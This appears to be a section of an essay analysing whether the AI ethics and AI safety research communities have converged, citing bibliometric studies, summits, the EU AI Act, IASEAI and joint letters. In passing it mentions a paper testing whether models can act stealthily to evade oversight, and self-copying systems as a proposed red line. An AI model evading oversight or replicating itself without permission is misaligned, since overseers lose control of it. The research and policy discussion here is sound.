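Roytburg and Miller give no homophily figure for individual years, so their study can't show whether the communities have been getting closer. Their yearly totals only count papers. The total fell from 1,871 in 2024 to 1,275 in 2025, at least partly because the 2025 proceedings of two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, were not yet available.

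The supplement to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study shows that the average similarity between ethics and safety papers has risen over the years. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared ethics and safety papers from the same year by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. Safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper, with no comparable movement in the other direction.

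If that is right, safety researchers are taking up subjects or language from AI ethics, which would fit Abbott's idea of absorption. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. A simpler explanation may be that researchers in both communities have turned to studying language models since ChatGPT appeared. Two abstracts about chatbots will look similar even if their authors have never read each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that the exploratory figures in the supplement, including this one, helped them draw up their categories but were too coarse for the detailed analysis.

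### Whether the inner wings meet

The fractal view predicts that some group within AI ethics is close to some group within AI safety. In the worked example, the likely pairs were technical fairness and sociotechnical safety researchers, and the technical researchers of both communities.

Papers that bridge the two communities often mention discrimination as a harm but seldom offer a technique for reducing it. Discrimination appears as a risk in 35 percent of disengaged papers, meaning those that ignore the other community, and in 42 to 50 percent of papers in the other three modes. Technical fairness research, which develops methods for measuring and reducing unfair outcomes, shows the opposite pattern, appearing in 29.7 percent of disengaged papers and 18 to 25 percent of the rest.

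Opaque automated decisions follow the same pattern. The group of risks that includes them is more common among papers in the three rarer modes, but methods for making systems transparent are less common, at 3 to 10 percent compared with 19 percent. The individual differences are not significant once Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh correct for the number of tests, so the figures don't establish that fairness engineers avoid the other side. But they also don't support the idea that fairness engineers are the bridge.

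A meeting of technical researchers looks even less likely, since robustness is absent from the bridging papers.

The bridging papers concentrate instead on values and moral reasoning, that is, which values an AI system should serve and how to settle conflicts between them. This subject belongs to both communities, since alignment researchers need to say what a system should be aligned with, and AI ethics researchers ask whose values count. These papers may well resemble each other across the divide, as Abbott's theory requires, but not in the way that the opposition between technical and sociotechnical research suggests. A philosopher who compares theories of value may be studying neither a model nor an institution.

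One finding hints at a sociotechnical wing of AI safety that leans towards AI ethics. Thirteen of the 38 safety papers that bridge the divide deal with public oversight, including audits and incident reporting. Raji and others in AI ethics have worked on audits for years. Only one of the 21 bridging papers from AI ethics deals with public oversight, though seven of the 26 confrontational ones do. The numbers are small, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to find these themes without checking the results against independent human judgement.

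The test is also stricter for technical papers than for others. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh instructed the model not to count combining a fairness metric with a robustness technique as integration unless the paper treats each as a concern of its own field. A researcher who borrows a method from the other community without saying so will usually count as disengaged. The study can therefore show that technical researchers rarely discuss the other community, but not that they do different work.

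When technical researchers in the two communities share a problem, they seem to work on it without discussing the divide. Evaluation is the best candidate for such a problem. About three quarters of both the ethics papers and the safety papers in the three rarer modes question what safety claims and tests establish. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote an ethics paper that says many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they measure. A safety paper warns that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may only be detecting whether the sentence contains a negation. Both complaints are about validity, as is Ren and colleagues' criticism of alignment benchmarks. Work on evaluation is most common among the 72 coexistence papers, at 67 percent, compared with 49 percent of the bridging papers.

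Papers that attack the other community are also surprisingly similar to bridging papers. Of the 15 themes the model found, 14 are about equally common in all three rarer modes, and the exception is how open research and models should be. Confrontational papers draw on the other community's list of risks and remedies nearly as often as bridging papers do. Writing about the other community seems to lead researchers to the same few subjects, whether they want to criticise it or work with it.

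Neither study sorts authors into technical and sociotechnical wings, so neither directly tests the prediction. A direct test would label each author by both wing and community, then count the links between the four groups. Both pairs of researchers have published their data, so someone could do this.

### Structure inside each community

*What holds AI safety together?* is a smaller study of AI safety alone. In it, a group of social science doctoral students mapped co-authorship across 200 papers from 2015 to 2025. They chose the papers by hand to represent what people in the field regard as its canon, using forum posts, reading lists and course syllabuses. The papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

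More than 95 percent of the authors belong to a single connected network, but academics and company employees form separate clusters within it. The people who connect the clusters have usually worked in both. Authors with several affiliations make up less than a tenth of the total but over 60 percent of the quarter who lie on the most paths between other authors. Most of those with several affiliations moved between universities and companies in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published the most papers, but they are less central than the leading universities because their staff write mainly with one another.

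The students also calculated how strongly institutions prefer partners of their own type. The result was 0.087, where 1 means that universities write only with universities and companies only with companies, and 0 means that type makes no difference. The students compare AI safety to a "trading zone", where organisations exchange knowledge, money and computing power while staying independent.

Several readers objected that 200 papers was too few. One pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with established safety researchers, had contributed to about 185 papers alone. Its mentors often come from other institutions, which might make universities look more central than they are. A hand-picked canon is also likely to favour well-connected authors. Even so, the main division the students found, between universities and companies, is different from the one between AI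 safety and AI ethics. On this evidence, AI safety has a clear internal structure, but it is the kind the plural view predicts.

There seems to be no matching co-authorship study of AI ethics, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say research on its community is largely lacking. The nearest is *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), in which Laufer, Jain and colleagues studied 224 papers from the conference's first four years. They mapped citations rather than co-authors, using an algorithm that groups papers that cite one another more than they cite the rest. One group was about fairness and machine learning, another about explaining models' decisions, and another about social science, ethics and accountability.

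That is close to the opposition between technical and sociotechnical research. An algorithm of this kind will find groups in almost any network, and Laufer and colleagues named the groups by reading the titles, so the map alone would be weak evidence. But they also surveyed people who had written, reviewed or organised for FAccT. Only 60 of the 918 people they emailed replied, and three quarters of those had a background in science or engineering. Their suggestions included valuing more kinds of inquiry and doing more to translate between the conference's disciplines. The researchers' count of topics also supported earlier complaints within FAccT that quantitative fairness research dominated.

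*Whose fairness?* (2026) divides up AI ethics differently, sorting 692 papers on AI bias by domain and country and comparing the meaning of their abstracts. The domains overlap a good deal, with a separation score of 0.26 on a scale where 1 means completely distinct.

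## Whether the two communities have drawn together since 2023

Since late 2023, researchers from AI ethics and AI safety have joined the same association, advised on the same official reports and signed some of the same letters. People call this convergence, but the word can mean that the communities work on the same problems, that they belong to the same institutions, or that the same people are active in both. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, two researchers can attend the same conference or sign the same letter without working on the same problems.

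If the communities are merging, ideas should travel in both directions, and a shared institution that has to cut subjects should drop some from each side. Abbott's theory suggests instead that one side absorbs the other's words and topics, and that the old split then reappears inside the shared institution. In that case, most of the borrowing should go one way, and members should keep arguing about what used to divide the communities, such as whether discrimination is a safety problem. Abbott doesn't discuss what happens when an institution has to cut subjects, but a camp will probably drop the topics it adopted recently first.

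### The summits and their reports

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Just before it opened, more than 100 trade unions, charities and individuals sent the prime minister an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity" because it left out the workers and communities most affected by AI. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that mentioned fairness, bias and privacy in a list but gave more space to the most capable models, their possible use in cyberattacks and biotechnology, and the difficulty of controlling them.

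Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, gave a speech in London on the first day of the summit. She described an elderly man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She wanted governments to define safety to include the full range of harms. The two agendas would then no longer compete for the word "safety", but officials would still have to decide which harms to work on first.

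The countries at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific review, the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition came out in January 2025. The senior advisers included Hinton and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and leading advocate of AI safety. They also included Alondra Nelson and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI. The second edition followed in February 2026. The table shows which subjects had their own sections.

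| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Labour market | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Yes | No |
| Environment | Yes | No |
| Copyright | Yes | No |
| Human autonomy | No | Yes |

The 2025 edition brought the two fields together on paper by covering discrimination, a topic from AI ethics, within a few pages of loss of control. It classed both as malfunctions. Many AI ethics researchers would reject this description of bias as a fault in the product, because a hiring program that prefers men may be working exactly as its buyer wants.

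Bengio and his co-authors limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", defined as risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. That definition favours the subjects of AI safety, because only an advanced program could escape control, while even an old and simple one can discriminate. The new section on human autonomy covers people who depend on AI companions or lose skills by relying on machines, which researchers in both communities study. The second edition didn't return to extinction alone, but the subjects it dropped came mostly from AI ethics. Someone who thinks the communities are merging could answer that other bodies now cover those subjects. The United Nations, for example, set up a scientific panel on AI with a wider remit in 2025.

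The later summits had broader agendas, and "safety" disappeared from their titles. The Paris meeting of February 2025 was the AI Action Summit, and the New Delhi meeting a year later was the AI Impact Summit. The Paris summit gave more time to jobs, the environment and AI in the public interest. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, then called it a "missed opportunity" because he thought it had paid too little attention to the dangers of advanced AI. The unions and charities had used the same phrase about Bletchley. The two complaints suggest that time spent on one agenda at these summits still came at the expense of the other. JD Vance, the American vice president, had little interest in either agenda and told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

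### Two sets of duties in one law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers both communities' concerns, but mostly in separate parts. One part regulates high-risk uses, including hiring, credit, education and policing, whatever the size of the model. Another regulates general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

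If a firm builds a hiring tool on a model of that size, it has to examine its data for bias, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the tool's decisions. The model's developer has to test it for systemic risks and reduce them, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. National authorities do most of the enforcement for the hiring tool, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises the model. The people doing this work could all comply with the law without talking to one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's term "compartmentalized coexistence" fits this well, since it includes collaborations in which one side handles fairness and the other handles alignment.

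The old dispute came up again over the part of the law that covers large models. The Commission asked independent experts to draft a code of practice on how developers could meet their duties. Bengio chaired one working group, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired another. The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside loss of control. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of additional risks that developers might consider, and civil society groups objected. The final code of July 2025 names four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is among the wider concerns they should consider when looking for other risks.

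This comes close to what Abbott's theory predicts. Experts and campaigners accepted a common framework, then argued about whether unfairness to particular groups belonged in its core. But the drafters had a legal reason to move discrimination to the second list. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and another part of it already deals with biased hiring tools. The drafters might have made the same choice even if they had no opinion about AI ethics or AI safety.

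### A joint association

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the most direct attempt to bring the two communities into one organisation. CDAC Network, a humanitarian organisation affiliated with IASEAI, says it grew out of the period after the Bletchley summit, when progress towards international cooperation had stalled. Russell chaired a steering committee from May 2024, and the association became a non-profit that November. It held its first conference at the OECD's Paris headquarters in February 2025. It now has more than 2,000 members, and its work covers community, research, policy and education.

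The association's leading members come from both sides. doc.surf's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*, a copy of an encyclopedia entry, lists Bengio and Tegmark on the steering committee, as well as Nelson and Kate Crawford, a co-founder of AI Now. CDAC Network lists Margaret Mitchell on a committee of the association's council, with Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's energy use, and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British centre for research on AI and society. Mitchell and Hinton both spoke at the first conference, according to *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference*, an account by the consultancy Forrester. The members from AI ethics are experienced and have their own reputations, so their presence is more than token.

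The association's money and management come more from AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's February grant notice, *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), recommends 1.85 million dollars for the association's general costs. A second notice with the same title (2026) adds 1.95 million dollars. Tegmark is the institute's president. Mark Nitzberg, the association's interim executive director, also runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, according to his profile page at the safety organisation FAR.AI, *Mark Nitzberg*. Russell founded that centre.

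Mitchell and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors rejected the Future of Life Institute's open letter in March 2023. She now advises an association that depends partly on the institute's money. This could be seen as reconciliation, since neither side had to apologise to work with the other. It could also be seen as AI safety absorbing AI ethics, since AI safety supplies the funds and the director, while AI ethics supplies advisers. A large grant from the Ford or MacArthur foundations, which helped to start DAIR, or a permanent director from AI ethics would be good evidence against absorption.

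More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second conference, held at UNESCO's headquarters in 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes one panel, which covered an index of AI and human rights, trends in governance, and an index of AI and democratic values. A speaker could cover all of these subjects without discussing loss of control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn about this kind of arrangement, in which panels run in parallel and each community states its priorities without facing hard questions from the other. But a single panel can't show whether the rest of the conference was like that.

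The proceedings that IASEAI published in July 2026 are just as mixed. One paper, by researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere, evaluates whether advanced models can act stealthily and understand their own situation, which would help them evade oversight. Another compares AI companies' environmental policies with their actual impact, and a third is about fairness in recommendation systems. Researchers from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute propose an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence.

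Only one of the 25 papers in the proceedings names both safety and ethics in its title. In that paper, which is about how rarely the two communities work together, Roytburg and Miller tell the association's members that this gap is their "defining challenge". Some other papers may combine the two sets of concerns without naming both in their titles. One is an argument for including cascading effects in safety evaluations, and another is about the sociotechnical side of risk assessment. Still, the proceedings are better evidence that the two communities share an institution than that they work on the same problems.

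Some of the association's ethics affiliates also come from outside the AI ethics community. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, which announced that it had become an affiliate, is mainly a centre for philosophers. Such institutes may have little to do with FAccT, so counting them would exaggerate how far the two communities have drawn together.

### Who signs what

Some researchers from the two communities were signing statements together before the Bletchley summit. In June 2023 FAccT published a statement on AI policy whose signatories included Gebru, Buolamwini and Birhane, as well as Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who works on alignment at MIT, and David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risk. Shared signatures in 2025 or 2026 are therefore weak evidence that the communities have drawn closer, unless the signatories endorsed something that one side had previously resisted.

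The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments for something both communities can support. It warns of engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and systematic violations of human rights. The French Center for AI Safety organised the call with two partners, one of them Nitzberg's centre at Berkeley. The journalist Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations in September 2025, according to the organisers' press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025). Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) counted more than 200 signatories that week, including Hinton and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. The organisers now count more than 300 prominent figures and over 90 organisations as signatories.

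The call is for an international agreement by the end of 2026, but it leaves governments to decide what to prohibit. The organisers' examples include mass surveillance, which AI ethics researchers have opposed for years, and systems that copy themselves without permission, which mainly worry AI safety researchers. Someone who cares about only one of these can sign without changing their view of the other. The support is real, but negotiators would have to choose between prohibitions, and the signatories might then split between ethics and safety again.

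The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence is harder to sign for very different reasons. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The condition about public support resembles the demand in AI ethics that people have a say in the systems that affect them. Gebru and Torres had also urged researchers to stop pursuing general systems. But anyone who signs has to treat superintelligence as something that companies might build, and many critics in AI ethics regard that assumption as part of the companies' marketing.

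The most surprising joint text is The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026). The Elders are a group of former leaders whom Nelson Mandela brought together in 2007. Sixteen people signed the declaration, which came out on 27 March 2026. Bengio and Russell did so along with four scholars who have influenced AI ethics:

- Crawford
- Nelson
- Cynthia Dwork, a Harvard computer scientist who helped to found the mathematical study of fairness
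- Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist whose 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions* attacked the same theory of planning that Agre came to reject.

The declaration calls for urgent action on peace and security, human rights, and the environment, and says that AI safety "must be broadened to include its social, political, and economic impact". Nelson and Lazar complained in 2023 that the technical safety agenda was inadequate, and less than three years later Bengio and Russell signed a text with much the same message. This is good evidence that two of the most prominent people in AI safety have moved towards AI ethics, or at least that they are willing to be seen doing so.

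Agreement required leaving out the central subject of AI safety. The declaration doesn't mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. It does call biological, chemical and nuclear risks potentially catastrophic, but people can cause those with an AI system that obeys them. The EU code and the 2026 report did the reverse. They kept loss of control and gave discrimination a minor place. The declaration therefore counts against the idea that AI safety always decides what shared texts cover.

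The Elders' declaration also leaves out a claim made by the critical wings of both communities, that some systems should never exist. Abolitionists say this of criminal risk scores, and Yudkowsky and Soares say it of superintelligence. The Elders declare that there is "nothing inevitable about how AI develops", but also that "AI is here to stay", and they want governments to steer the technology. The signatories settled on regulation, which is easier to agree on because people can want the same regulator for different reasons.

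### Critics who stayed outside

AI Now and DAIR have continued the argument despite these joint efforts. In its 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, AI Now argued that the main question about AI is who holds power over whom, and that the promise of AGI helps a few companies justify their growth. In *The AI Con*, published the same year, DAIR research director Alex Hanna and Emily Bender repeat the charge that people who predict doom spread the hype of those selling AI.

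Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, has a different complaint. She trained in the safety of systems such as nuclear plants, where engineers decide in advance how much risk to life is acceptable and then must show that the system stays below it. In "Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security" (2025), she and Sarah Myers West, one of AI Now's directors, accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism". They argue that these groups have replaced established methods with vaguer ones, and that warnings about existential risk and an arms race have helped justify lower standards for military AI.

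Khlaaf and West accuse AI safety of taking its name from an older discipline without its methods. If they are right, the shared vocabulary can hide the loss of those methods. Suppose engineers must show that a control system will fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. A developer who reports that a model refused 98 percent of harmful requests has also produced a safety figure, but it does not measure how often the model will cause an accident in use. AI safety researchers can reply that nobody knows how to establish such a failure rate for a language model, which is why they are looking for new methods. That reply is a reasonable defence of their research but a weak argument for putting such a model in a weapon.

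DAIR's choice of research topics also shows its distance from AI safety. Gebru and Hanna co-wrote a 2025 AIES paper about treating data workers, the people who label and sort material for AI systems, as authorities on their own work. A safety researcher who wants better training labels depends on the same workers but would usually ask whether the labels are accurate, while DAIR's researchers ask who gets to decide what the work means and how to study it.

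### Safety institutes without the name

The British AI Safety Institute's founding document of November 2023 gave it a broad remit to evaluate AI systems for dangerous uses, effects on society, security and loss of control. In February 2025, ministers renamed the institute, took bias off its agenda and added a team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office.

However, later that year the institute's researchers and university colleagues published a study of political persuasion in which nearly 77,000 British adults talked to chatbots. This subject fits a security agency because a hostile government might use such chatbots to influence an election. Unequal treatment by a benefits office or an employer doesn't fit, even though it may affect more people in an ordinary week. The institute kept some sociotechnical research but dropped the question of fairness, so Abbott's theory explains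 only part of the result. Ministers made that choice, rather than the institute's researchers.

The US government turned against the language of both communities. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the American safety institute had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to research partners and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on managing AI risks. An executive order that month, titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", required agencies to buy only language models that met its standard of ideological neutrality.

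The ethics community lost more than the safety community. The same Action Plan called for research on how to interpret and control AI systems, and for tests of whether advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. Technical safety research could therefore continue under another name, but the administration objected to both the purpose and the vocabulary of research on discrimination. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation had already begun cancelling grants related to diversity and misinformation.

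These decisions could push the communities together or apart. Both now oppose people who want no restraint on AI companies, which gives them a reason to cooperate. But a safety researcher who needs a government grant has a reason to describe her work as security and keep it away from fairness. In Abbott's account, absorption follows when one academic camp defeats another. Here, elected governments chose between the camps' subjects for their own reasons, and they could reverse that choice even if no researcher changed her mind.

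### Which side borrows from the other

Such decisions affect research papers less, and in their papers safety researchers draw on AI ethics more than ethics researchers draw on AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 40 percent of safety papers refer to AI ethics at least once, while 25 percent of ethics papers refer to AI safety. Most of these references are in passing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think AI safety's larger share of "compartmentalized coexistence" papers may be due to researchers following calls for sociotechnical safety research without fully taking in the older work in AI ethics.

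They mention two dangers of working side by side in this way. People may cite the other community's concerns as cover, without changing their own methods or priorities. Researchers may also reinvent the other community's ideas because they don't read or cite its work. The second danger closely resembles Abbott's "rediscovery". For example, a safety researcher might conclude that an evaluation should examine how staff use a model as well as the model itself. If she cites no earlier work, her readers may think the idea began in AI safety, although Selbst and colleagues made a similar argument about courts in 2019.

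AI ethics has in return borrowed the word "alignment", which AI safety made common in AI research. At AIES in 2025, a session called "Alignment with Whom?" included a paper on aligning language models with diverse human values and another on the problems of aggregating such values. The question in the session's title is typical of AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar dispute in papers that discuss the other community. Some researchers use a safety technique, such as training a model on people's preferences, to decide which values the model should follow, while others doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target.

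If the communities were simply merging, that disagreement should cut across them. Abbott's theory suggests it would instead divide each community into people who want to make alignment work and people who question the project. Both are possible, and counting papers by community and position would help decide between them. So far, shared words are easier to find than shared subjects. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labelled the 1,775 ethics papers with up to three risks each, they used the label for biased automated decisions 843 times and the label for jailbreaking and cyberattacks seven times.

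AI ethics also has a place for people who do not want a joint project with AI safety. The AIES 2026 call for papers, posted by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, invites work on "critique, resistance, and refusal" and on cases where people decided not to adopt AI. Someone who thinks a hospital or police force should not use an AI system can make that argument there without calling it safety research.
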